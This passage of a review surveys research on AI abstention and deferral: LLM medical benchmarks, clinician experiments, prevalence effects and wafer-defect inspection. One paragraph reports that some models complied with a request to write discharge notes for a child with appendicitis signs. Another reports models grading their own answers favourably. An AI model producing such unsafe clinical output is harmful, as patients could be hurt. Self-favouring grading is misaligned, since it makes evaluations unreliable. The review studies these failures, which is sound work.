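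*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) found that newer models, tested between November 2025 and April 2026, also often answer when they should abstain. Half of the exam questions had no correct answer, and the prompt allowed abstention. Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked an answer on 55% of the unanswerable MedQA questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 81%, with GPT-5.4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1 in between. Instructing the models to abstain unless highly confident lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29%, but also lost accuracy on answerable questions.

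The value of such an instruction depends on how common unanswerable questions are. In the other four models, it reduced invalid answers by about 18 percentage points and accuracy on answerable questions by about 1 point. If 5% of real questions were unanswerable, a model would give about 9 fewer invalid answers per 1,000 questions and about 9 or 10 fewer correct ones. The instruction could still be worthwhile if a clinician supplied the withheld answers.

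### Vague questions and urgent ones

Handler and colleagues also gave the five models 861 questions without answer choices, as a patient would ask them. The questions came from HealthBench, a public collection of health conversations with scoring criteria from physicians. When a question lacked important details but contained no danger signs, the models answered without asking for clarification 81% of the time on average. But when a question suggested an emergency, they failed to urge prompt care only 19% of the time.

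A safety instruction reduced inappropriate answers by 4 to 8 percentage points across the 861 questions, without making the models more hesitant when they had enough information. The original prompt included a request for a "clear, direct" response, which may have encouraged some of the early answers.

The models also did badly on 191 queries that physicians had designed to provoke unsafe advice. The share of inappropriate answers ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 91% for DeepSeek R1. One query described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

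GPT-5.4 scored best on the HealthBench questions, but it graded the answers, including its own, so its ranking is open to some doubt. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) found that four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did. However, Claude Opus 4.7 also graded the HealthBench answers and mostly agreed with GPT-5.4, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

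A model may also need to abstain when grading answers. Philipp and colleagues let ten physicians and nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, decline to grade an answer. The physicians declined more often on questions they found harder. Seven of the nine models declined to grade at most about one in 200 answers.

### Too early and too often in psychiatry

A model can also err by abstaining when it has enough information. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) measured both this mistake and diagnosing with too little information, using 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Psychiatrists decided whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, how much of the note a reader needed to reach it. The July 2026 benchmark covers GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral 3.1 24B, Qwen 3 32B, two sizes of Gemma 3, and the medical models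 MedGemma 27B and Med42-v2 8B.

When given the full note and allowed to abstain, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists considered insufficient. Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90% of them. Mistral abstained more often on these notes, but it also abstained on nearly 60% of the sufficient ones.

About 9% of the notes were insufficient, so excessive abstention can affect far more patients than diagnosing too early. Mistral's rate implies more than 500 abstentions on sufficient notes. Even if it had also abstained on every insufficient note, clinicians would have received at least five sufficient notes for each insufficient one.

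Some of those 500 abstentions may have prevented errors, because the benchmark counts an abstention as excessive if the note supports a diagnosis, even when the model would have got the diagnosis wrong. The models' accuracy ranged from around 75% for the easiest categories of illness to below 10% for the hardest. The psychiatrists' labels do not show whether a clinician would have done better on the notes on which the models abstained.

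Presacan and colleagues also revealed the notes one section at a time, starting with the presenting symptoms. When prompted only for a diagnosis, the models usually gave one before the psychiatrists considered the evidence sufficient. When more information was needed after the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral requested it in over half of cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 in fewer than a tenth. Early diagnoses were less accurate than those made at the right time. Telling the models to ask or abstain when unsure reduced early diagnoses, but it left many patients without a diagnosis even after the last section.

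### Asking before deferring

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (October 2026), Yang and Wu tested whether a separate option to ask for more evidence makes a model safer. They revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients, which gave 200 cases. A model could diagnose or defer immediately, or ask for one more item of evidence before doing either. They compared Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, and at least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases.

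Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same cases with only two choices, diagnosing or abstaining. The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the changes they report.

| Qwen's 200 cases | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the extra choices, Qwen made 2 fewer wrong diagnoses, a difference that chance could easily explain, and 27 fewer correct ones. If a clinician who never erred took every case without a diagnosis, the extra choices would add 29 referrals, or about 15 for each error averted.

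This small gain did not come from better questions. When Qwen had all the evidence, it made 7 fewer wrong diagnoses, but it also asked for more information in half of those cases, though there was none left to give. When evidence was missing and a question could have helped, it made 5 more wrong diagnoses than before, judging by the totals.

Yang and Wu then compared giving Qwen the item of information it requested with giving it one picked at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases with the requested item and 57% with the random one. Its diagnoses were right about 65% of the time with the requested item and 67% with the random one. Extra information may therefore make a model more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more reliable.

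Outside knowledge may help a model ask better questions. In *KnowGuard*, Dang, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected a model to a network of medical facts from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines and had it question a simulated patient. They report that diagnostic accuracy was 3.93% higher, and conversations 7.27 turns shorter on average, than with the best earlier method. COMPOSER's language-model step needs no conversation because it searches notes that clinicians have already written.

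### When to commit during an emergency call

Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to listen as ambulance responders ask questions and choose when to suggest a diagnosis. The training conversations came with a final diagnosis but no record of when it first became clear, so the researchers sampled eight diagnoses at each of several successive points in every conversation. They then looked for the earliest point after the opening from which at least six of the eight stayed correct, and trained the model to wait before that point and diagnose after it.

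They then refined the model with rewards for accuracy, timing and consistency. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct first diagnosis, −4.5 for a wrong one and −1.5 for never giving one. On this reward alone, giving a diagnosis has a higher expected reward than staying silent once the chance of being right exceeds about 55%. This threshold follows from the same reasoning as Chow's rule.

The November 2026 study tested DoC on transcripts of 60 simulated emergencies, alongside Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and GPT-6 Sol (September 2026).

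| Model | First diagnosis correct | Later predictions wrong or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| DoC | 76.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.8% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 75.0% | 18.1% |

A clinician with emergency medical technician certification read the same transcripts step by step. The clinician's first diagnosis was correct in 68% of cases, compared with 75% for DoC in the same run, but the clinician made it slightly earlier. By the end of the conversation, the clinician was correct in 90% of cases and DoC in 80%.

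The clinician then reviewed DoC's predictions with the correct diagnosis visible and rated them helpful in 35 cases (58%), neutral in 5 (8%) and harmful in 20 (33%). In the 25 cases where the predictions were not rated helpful, the clinician's main complaint was a wrong diagnosis in 11, poor timing in 6, failure to commit to a diagnosis in 4 and a later change of diagnosis in 4. One person made these ratings after the event. No responder used DoC during a call, so the ratings do not show whether it would have changed anyone's care.

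### From written cases to harm

These benchmarks show that models often answer when they should not, and that changing the prompt can make them abstain too often instead of answering too early. An inappropriate answer to a written case is a potential harm, since its effect depends on whether a patient or clinician acts on it. Results for one model are also weak evidence about its successors, which may respond differently to the same prompt.

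The benchmarks provide even less evidence about the benefit of abstaining, because almost none of them measures whether the clinician who receives a withheld case does better. The pilot of guided deferral came closer by measuring how people's answers changed, but its participants were not specialists.

Clinicians may also misdiagnose the cases a model declines. In the psychiatric study, two psychiatrists who both considered a note sufficient gave the same detailed diagnosis only 80% of the time. In the emergency transcripts, the clinician's first diagnoses were less accurate than DoC's, so deferring to that clinician early in a call could have added errors. Waiting for more information would probably have helped both the clinician and DoC.

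## How clinicians decide when the model abstains

Most simulations of deferral, including CoDoC's, assume that people who are told the model has abstained decide as they would without a model. If they don't, the simulation uses the wrong human error rate for deferred cases when it calculates the error rate of the whole system.

Clinicians may look more closely than assumed when they learn that the AI could not decide, or less closely if they take its abstention as reassurance. Disease may also be more common among referred cases than in ordinary work, and more of the cases may be hard.

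### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption in a preregistered online experiment with 259 US clinicians, most of them senior hospital physicians. Each clinician read nine of 45 written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct answer.

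The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for every condition. The remaining 134, chosen at random, used a version that withheld some scores and indicated that it was deferring to them.

The study used a real model with an artificial abstention rule. The researchers used the known answers to choose which 28 of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. The model was right on only 10% of those, compared with 91% of the other 107. No ordinary confidence score separates errors this cleanly, but choosing by hand let the researchers study how clinicians respond to abstention without a poor rule affecting the results.

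The table covers only the conditions for which the model's predictions were mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention removed most of the harm that wrong predictions did to diagnosis and kept the benefit of the good predictions, which raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 86% in both groups. Weighted by the size of the two sets of predictions, overall accuracy was roughly 77% for clinicians alone, 80% when they saw every prediction and 81% with abstention. The model alone would score about 74%.

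However, the clinicians made different kinds of mistakes when the AI abstained. They missed 46% of diagnoses, compared with 39% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. They also missed 42% of treatments, compared with 31% without AI, and this increase was statistically significant. A simulation based on unaided decisions would therefore predict that 31 of every 100 patients who need treatment for a condition on which the AI abstains go without it, whereas the experiment suggests 42.

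Abstaining instead of showing wrong predictions prevented many unnecessary treatments but did not prevent missed treatments. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would not notice this difference, and a missed treatment may be the worse error in respiratory failure.

### How far the result can be trusted

The clinicians answered a survey that took about 20 minutes, and their answers did not affect any patient's care. They might treat real patients more readily or more cautiously.

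The fixed order of the cases is a more serious problem. The cases without AI always came first, so the comparison with unaided clinicians mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of being further into the survey. If clinicians became less thorough as they went on, missed treatments would rise in both AI groups, and they did rise by almost the same amount in both. Random assignment makes only the comparison between those two groups reliable, and it shows no difference in missed treatments. Repeating the experiment with the cases in shuffled order would show whether abstention itself caused the increase.

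The AI also withheld only part of its output for the 23 affected patients, hiding 28 predictions and showing clinicians the other 41. The result may not apply to a screening program that refers a whole mammogram without giving its readers any score. With only 28 hidden predictions, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for missed treatments under abstention runs from 31% to 53%.

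### Why clinicians might miss more

Clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by making clinicians confirm, before they could continue, that a deferral meant the tool "may or may not" believe the patient had the condition. People can pass such a check and still make the mistake later. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give an invented example of a related mistake, in which a busy radiologist signs off a mammogram because the AI has marked nothing on it, and misses a small tumour.

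The visible scores may also have drawn attention away from the conditions whose scores were hidden. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for pneumonia.

Abstention may also have made the cases seem harder. On a four-point scale, clinicians rated the difficulty at 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with abstention. The change is small, and it is not obvious why perceived difficulty would lead to missed treatments but not unnecessary ones.

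The three explanations predict different results if researchers change the experiment or divide up its data:

| Comparison | Silence read as "absent" | Attention drawn to visible scores | Case seems harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all three scores instead of some | misses stay high | misses return to the unaided level | misses stay high |
| Patients with a high visible score against patients with only low ones | similar misses | more misses with a high score | similar misses |
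| Call a case difficult, with no AI involved | no effect | no effect | misses rise |

The second comparison needs no new experiment, although 23 patients may be too few to give a clear answer.

### When the message helped

Abstention had a better effect in an earlier experiment by Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs, and a model had deferred on all of them. Twenty came with no message, twenty with a note that the AI had deferred, twenty with the AI's prediction, and twenty with both.

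| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "Deferred" only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that the researchers report. Guessing would give 50%. The messages came in mixed order, so this experiment avoids the main weakness of the clinical one.

Bondi and colleagues suggest that the word "deferred" told people an image was difficult and made them concentrate. Concentrating could help more with photographs than with respiratory failure. Someone who looks longer at a photograph may spot an animal on the horizon, but a clinician who rereads a case still has to decide which of several overlapping causes to treat. The participants also answered only one question about each image, with no other predictions to distract them. The main measure was accuracy, which counts a missed animal the same as a false alarm.

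Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall because people followed it most when it was wrong. Showing the prediction on its own raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on images the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. By these figures, showing a prediction helps only if the model is right on more than about 63% of the cases it defers. The researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on exactly half. Across all the images it deferred, the model was right on about 58%, so showing its predictions would still have lowered accuracy, though by less than one point.

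People also tended to struggle with the images the model got wrong. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of the images it had misclassified. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for experts. When two specialists took the same test, the word "deferred" helped both, but the effects of the messages combined somewhat differently.

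### More disease among the referred cases

Readers often miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. One explanation is that people who rarely find a target start to require stronger evidence before they report one.

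The effect also appears in medicine. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a 2013 study of mammography, found that readers missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they detected at 50%. False alarms fell at the lower prevalence, but not significantly. The settings also differed because the low-prevalence cases appeared to be real patients, while the high-prevalence cases were obviously part of an experiment. However, that difference should have made readers more careful at low prevalence.

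Deferral greatly changes the prevalence of cancer among the exams clinicians read. North American screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In the AI group of the MASAI trial, cancer was present in about 0.6% of all exams but in about 7% of those with the highest risk score. If readers of these high-risk exams respond as people did in the laboratory, they will miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms than their past decisions suggest. A simulation built on those decisions would then overestimate missed cancers and underestimate recalls. The rise in recalls in the AITIC trial fits this pattern, although the AI's marks on the images could also explain it.

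The effect should be the opposite for low-risk exams that a person still reads. MASAI's lowest-scoring group had about one cancer per 5,000 exams, and at that rate a reader may go months without seeing a cancer.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, examined how much deferral distorts the mix of cases and how this affects people. They first ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Collapsed lungs appeared in 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of the test images, they referred 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the condition was as common in the test images as in training, it appeared in 12% to 16% of the referred images.

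Then 226 people each sorted 150 galaxy images that a model had deferred, labelling each one "smooth" or "non-smooth". Some people saw an even split of the two classes, while for others nine in ten images belonged to one class. People correctly identified 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when the split was even and 62% when they were common, which is the reverse of the prevalence effect. In the lopsided groups, most images belonged to the class that people judged less accurately, so people sorted about 65% of images correctly, compared with 75% in the balanced group.

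Pesenti and colleagues think that the participants distrusted long runs of the same answer, as students do in multiple-choice exams. In an exploratory analysis of the lopsided groups, the longer someone had given one answer, the more likely a switch to the other was to be wrong. The participants had seen equal numbers of examples of each class, weren't told the real split, and got no feedback, so they may well have expected a balanced set. Mammogram readers, by contrast, know that cancer is rare. How clinicians respond to referred cases may therefore depend on the mix they expect, but the galaxy experiment included no clinicians.

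### Fatigue and loss of skill

When a model keeps the easy cases, people are left with mostly difficult ones. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that existing deferral methods treat a person's accuracy as constant. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times the typical 50. This single case illustrates the concern that fatigue lowers accuracy, but it does not show by how much.

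Their own method decides who should take each new case based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled in the session. They tested it on simulated people whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. In one example curve, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then falls towards 50%, passing 72.5% once the person has handled half of the session's cases. If the model is right on 80% of the hard cases, deferring them to this person prevents errors early in the session but adds errors by that point.

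The method was more accurate than earlier ones at the same coverage, but the researchers tested it in a simulation that assumed fatigue. The simulation also adds the same amount of fatigue for every case, easy or hard, so it cannot show whether 50 difficult scans tire a radiologist more than 50 ordinary ones, which is the particular worry with deferral.

In the galaxy experiment, accuracy did not fall over the 150 deferred images, whatever the mix of classes. But sorting galaxies for part of an hour is much less demanding than a day of reading scans. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports that Hemmer and colleagues found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI chose which cases to delegate to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. According to Pesenti and colleagues, the comparison was with items picked at random.

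The experiments described here each lasted a single session, so they could not detect a loss of skill that would take months or years to appear. Clinicians who stop seeing ordinary cases could plausibly lose their sense of normal variation, and trainees might never acquire it. This would matter most if the model failed and they had to handle every case. But hard cases might sharpen clinicians' judgment if they found out the correct diagnosis soon enough to learn from it. A hospital could test for either effect by assessing clinicians each year on a fixed mix of easy and hard cases, and comparing those who work with a deferring model with those who do not.

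### Advice on the other cases

When an AI advises and a person makes every decision, the AI's abstentions on some cases can affect how people treat its advice on the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 people making eight financial decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision and withheld advice from the other on two decisions chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people changed their answer to follow it.

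Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, acceptance of the AI's advice was 38.2% when advice was constant and 53.3% after abstention. Among the others, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute it to mental effort, since confident people must keep weighing the AI's view against their own and abstention gives them a rest.

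The study's design allows another explanation. When one group got no advice, the other was advised to switch to a different good option, even if their first choice was already good. Confident people may have tired of these needless corrections, in which case abstention helped only by sparing them poor advice. Doctors who ignore accurate AI advice might respond the same way, but a financial quiz with paid volunteers is weak evidence about them.

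### Remedies

The wording of the message is the easiest thing to change, and the Serengeti experiment supports telling people plainly that the AI has deferred while hiding its doubtful prediction. A prediction may do less harm if people see it after giving their own answer, as they did in the pilot of guided deferral for spinal reports, where guidance did help. None of these studies directly compared early and late predictions, so the timing may not be why the guidance helped.

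For a patient with several possible diagnoses, the display could also show "no opinion" differently from a low score and ask the clinician to record a judgment on each condition for which the model abstained. This would address both the misreading of missing scores and the influence of the visible ones, but it remains a proposal, as does Pesenti and colleagues' suggestion that hospitals tell clinicians how the mix of referred cases differs from their usual work.

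One attempt to counter the prevalence effect failed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated screening task in which researchers inserted fake targets to make targets seem more common. Participants found more of the real targets because they became more willing to report one, without getting better at telling targets from normal tissue. In the second experiment, false alarms rose almost threefold, to about 20%, and a screening program that recalled that share of healthy women would overwhelm its clinics.

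The evidence that training helps clinicians when the AI abstains is indirect at best. Among the 78 clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment who had used decision-support software before, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher under abstention than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the 181 who had not. But the experienced group was older and included more men and more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference. A trial could test this by randomly assigning half of its clinicians to practise on cases where the AI abstains and see the correct diagnosis after each one.

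## Abstention in visual inspection of manufactured parts

In a factory, a camera photographs each part or a tester measures it, and a classifier passes the part, rejects it or names the defect. If the classifier can abstain, parts with uncertain classifications go to an inspector or engineer.

An escaped defect is a faulty part that passes inspection and reaches the customer. A false reject is a good part that the factory scraps or reworks. Suppose an escape costs $500, a false reject $20 and an engineer's second look $2. If the engineer never makes a mistake, then under the cost rule for referral given earlier, the classifier should pass parts with less than a 0.4% probability of a defect, reject those above 90% and refer the rest.

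### Wafer maps

Much of the research on abstention in inspection uses semiconductor wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which factories make many chips at once. A tester checks every chip, and a wafer map marks each position as pass or fail. The failed chips often form a shape, such as a ring around the edge, a cluster or a scratch, and each shape suggests a different production fault. Byun and Baek (2020), in *Mixed Pattern Recognition Methodology on Wafer Maps with Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that many engineers still check these maps by eye.

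Other systems inspect the wafer's surface. *Convolutional Neural Network for Wafer Surface Defect Classification* (Cheon, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers that identify the type of surface defect in electron-microscope images, which helps manufacturers decide whether they can repair a wafer and send it to the next step.

A wrong label on a wafer map can lead engineers to investigate the wrong cause or allow a faulty machine to keep spoiling wafers. It does not itself send a bad chip to a customer, because the tester has already marked each chip. Wafer-map studies therefore measure missed patterns, false patterns and misnamed patterns, which are only indirectly related to escaped defects and false rejects.

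### Training to a coverage target

In selective learning, a network learns during training which cases to leave unclassified, whereas an ordinary confidence threshold is added after training. *Wafer Map Defect Patterns Classification using Deep Selective Learning* (Alawieh, Boning and Pan, 2020) describes a network with one output for the defect pattern and another for whether to classify the wafer or abstain.

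The network could lower its average loss simply by keeping only the easiest wafers, so the training loss includes a penalty for falling below a coverage target:

**selective loss = average loss on kept wafers + λ × (shortfall in coverage)²**

The shortfall is zero when coverage meets the target, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Alawieh and colleagues averaged this loss with the ordinary loss on all wafers, so that the network would learn from the hard wafers as well as the easy ones.

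The data came from WM-811K, a public collection of industrial wafer maps with eight defect patterns and a "none" class. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that, without abstaining, each network would have made the same 652 errors as the one that labelled every wafer.

| Coverage target | Wafers labelled | Accuracy on those | Wafers left for engineers | Model errors among them |
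|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,871 | 94.0% | 0 | – |
| 75% | 9,689 (89%) | 96.6% | 1,182 | about 323 |
| 50% | 5,650 (52%) | 99.0% | 5,221 | about 595 |
| 20% | 2,964 (27%) | 99.1% | 7,907 | about 625 |

The published coverage for the 50% target is 57.9%, but the wafer counts give 52%.

As the target falls, averting each additional error takes more referrals. If engineers never err, meeting the 75% target takes about 4 referrals per error averted. Going from 75% to 50% takes about 15 more referrals for each additional error averted, and going from 50% to 20% takes about 90.

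The 99.0% accuracy also hides poor results on some defects. Wafers with no pattern or an edge ring made up 94% of those the network labelled at the 50% target. Of the 966 wafers with scratches, random failures or clusters, it labelled only 43, and the published recall figures imply that it got about 35 of those wrong. Engineers would have seen nearly all of these 966 wafers, but they could not have trusted the network's labels on the rest.

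In 2022, Yoon and Kang presented a semi-automatic system that used the classifier's uncertainty to decide whether to label a wafer or refer it to a process engineer. Chu and Chung describe the system in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) and cite Yoon and Kang for the expectation that a wafer-map classifier should reach about 99% accuracy before a factory uses it.

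### Returning a pair of defects

Chu and Chung's framework, from September 2026, adds an option between deciding and referring. The classifier can output two plausible defects and let the engineer choose between them. The engineer doesn't need to choose if both defects require the same repair.

The framework first measures which defects resemble each other. It describes each training wafer with 23 numbers that cover how the failed chips are spread from centre to edge and around the rim, and what shape they form. For each pair of defect types, it then calculates how well one type's typical measurements fit wafers of the other. These similarity scores also guide training, so that the network learns to give some probability to lookalike defects.

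For a new wafer, the framework applies three rules:

- If the top label has a probability of at least 95%, it decides automatically.
- If not, and the two most likely labels are sufficiently similar defects, it returns both.
- Otherwise, it sends the wafer for full review.

Any pair that includes "no pattern" has a similarity of zero, so the wafer goes to full review. At the chosen setting, only two or three of the 56 ordered pairs of defects fail the similarity test. In practice, the framework returns a pair when it is unclear which defect the wafer has, and sends the wafer to full review when it is unclear whether there is a defect at all.

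| | Decided automatically | Pair returned | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wafers | 94.2% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Number, out of 34,590 | 32,589 | 669 | 1,332 |
| Top label correct | 99.75% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Correct label in top two | – | 95.2% | 96.1% |

These figures are averages over four training runs of one network design. Six other designs gave similar results, with automatic decisions on 92% to 95% of wafers.

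If the classifier had labelled every wafer, it would have mislabelled about 579, or 1.7%. If engineers labelled every referred wafer correctly, only the roughly 81 errors among the automatic decisions would remain, and averting each error would take about 4 referrals. But the classifier's top label was right on three-quarters of the referred wafers, so referral would increase total errors if engineers mislabelled more than a quarter of them.

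Chu and Chung do not report how many of the 81 errors were missed patterns. If all 81 were, the system would have missed 1.6% of the wafers with a pattern.

A pair of labels can also mislead the engineer. In about 32 of the 669 cases, neither label was correct, and about 21 of those wafers had no pattern. An engineer who simply chose one of the two labels for a wafer with no pattern would report a defect that was not there. Adding "neither" as a choice might prevent some of these errors, though nobody has tested whether engineers would use it.

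The researchers who created WM-811K found that some wafers labelled "center" could reasonably be called "donut" or "local". Each wafer has only one recorded label, so an engineer who chose another reasonable label would count as wrong. Chu and Chung therefore could not check whether engineers would accept both labels in a pair, and they recommend collecting several opinions on each wafer.

### What a pair saves

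Chu and Chung estimated the savings by assuming that a full review costs 1 unit and a wrong automatic decision costs 10. If checking a pair costs 0.2, their framework costs 0.0656 per wafer, 19% less than the 0.0810 when every uncertain wafer gets a full review.

This calculation leaves out the cost of engineers' mistakes. If engineers always chose from the pair, the 32 cases where neither option is correct would add about 0.009 to the cost per wafer, and the saving would shrink to about 8%. If checking a pair cost half as much as a full review, the saving would almost disappear.

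A simpler rule might also be cheaper. Chu and Chung tested one that returns the two most likely labels whenever their probabilities total at least 95%, including pairs such as "scratch or no pattern". It was equally accurate on automatic decisions and sent only 1.2% of wafers for full review, but returned pairs for 4.8%. They left this rule out of their cost comparison, but using their cost figures, it comes to about 0.044 per wafer, a third less than their framework.

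They object that a pair containing "no pattern" is less informative because it does not give the engineer two specific defects to compare. About three-quarters of the simpler rule's pairs were of this kind. But the simpler rule would still take less effort overall unless checking such a pair took more than about 80% of the effort of a full review. Engineers may well answer "Is this a scratch or nothing?" faster than an open question, and a factory could find out by timing them on both.

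### Solder defects and device reports

In October 2026, Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman tested abstention in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* on two datasets, neither of which came from images. The first came from a simulation of circuit-board assembly, in which a network used six readings, such as humidity and solder-paste thickness, to predict an open circuit, a solder bridge or no defect. The second contained 266,170 reports about medical devices sent to the US Food and Drug Administration.

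The network has an extra output, the "reservation". Training treats the outputs as a bet divided among the possible classes and the reservation. The share on the correct class is multiplied by *k*, the reserved share is returned unchanged, and the rest is lost. Training maximises the average logarithm of the total return. If *k* is below 1, the best strategy is to reserve everything, and if *k* exceeds the number of classes, the best strategy is to reserve nothing.

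Butt and colleagues' formulas imply that, with three classes and a *k* of 2, a perfectly trained network reserves more than it bets on any class when the most likely class has a probability below 75%. They present the reservation as a response to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data. But the best strategy depends only on the class probabilities, so the network reserves more when a case is ambiguous, and nothing in that strategy makes it reserve more when an input is unfamiliar. They did not test the network on a new type of defect.

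| Data | Share withheld | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy on retained cases | Model errors withheld per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated solder defects | 9% | 95.1% | 98.2% | about 32 |
| Harder simulation | about 10% | 87.6% | 89.9% | about 33 |
| Device reports | about 10% | 94.7% | 97.2% | about 28 |

Butt and colleagues report that abstention lowered the error rate on retained cases by 63% in the first simulation and 19% in the harder one. Abstention caught almost the same number of errors in both (last column, calculated from their figures), but more errors remained among the retained cases in the harder simulation. In all three tests, a reviewer who never erred would need about three or four referrals to avert each error.

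The study does not show how the number of escaped defects changed, because Butt and colleagues report overall accuracy, which counts open circuits and solder bridges passed as sound together with good boards flagged as faulty. The device reports do not show this either, because they concern products that had already left the factory. The network sorted these reports by outcome, as malfunction, injury, serious injury or death.

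### The engineer's share of the errors

None of these three studies recorded an engineer's decision on a referred item or timed a review. Alawieh and colleagues call their method "a perfect allocation of resources" because it sends engineers the riskiest wafers, but wafers that are risky for the network may also be difficult for the engineer. Butt and colleagues put human review outside the scope of their work, and Chu and Chung leave a trial with engineers to future research.

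The studies show how accurate engineers would have to be for referral to reduce whole-system error. At Alawieh and colleagues' 75% target, engineers would have to be wrong on fewer than about 27% of the referred wafers. At the 50% target, the limit drops to about 11% because the extra referrals include many wafers that the network would have labelled correctly. For Butt and colleagues' tests, the limits range from about 28% to 36%.

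Defect patterns would also be more common among the wafers engineers see than among wafers overall. In Chu and Chung's test, 15% of all wafers had a defect pattern, compared with 41% of those sent for full review and 97% of those returned with a pair. The experiments on prevalence described earlier suggest that this difference can alter people's decisions, so an engineer's accuracy on ordinary wafers may not apply to referred ones. A factory could measure accuracy on referred wafers by adding wafers with known causes to the review queue.

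If a full review took five minutes and checking a pair took one, engineers would need about 122 hours to handle Chu and Chung's 34,590 test wafers. They would need about 167 hours if every referred wafer got a full review, and nearly 2,900 if every wafer in the test did. Most of the saving would therefore come from the automatic decisions rather than from checking pairs.

### Measuring again instead of calling an engineer

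An inspection system can also take another measurement when it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (Dekhovich, Smith and Soloviev, 2026) describes a system that scans a wafer one patch at a time. After each patch, a classifier estimates the probability of every defect type, and a conformal test checks whether the system can label each type "present" or "absent". If any type is left without a label, a second network chooses the most useful patch to scan next.

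The system reduced scanning time by about 40% and was 98.4% accurate on a collection of wafer maps with up to four defects each. Abstention saves work here because the alternative is to scan the whole surface of every wafer. A difficult wafer takes extra scanner time, which a factory can measure more easily than an engineer's accuracy. But more scanning helps only if the missing information is on the wafer, so it cannot resolve a disagreement about what to call a defect that lies between two types.

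Dekhovich and colleagues set preliminary cut-offs, use them to decide when to stop scanning a second group of wafers, and then calculate new cut-offs from the results. They acknowledge that the usual conformal guarantee no longer holds exactly, because using the new cut-offs changes when scanning stops.

### New types of defect

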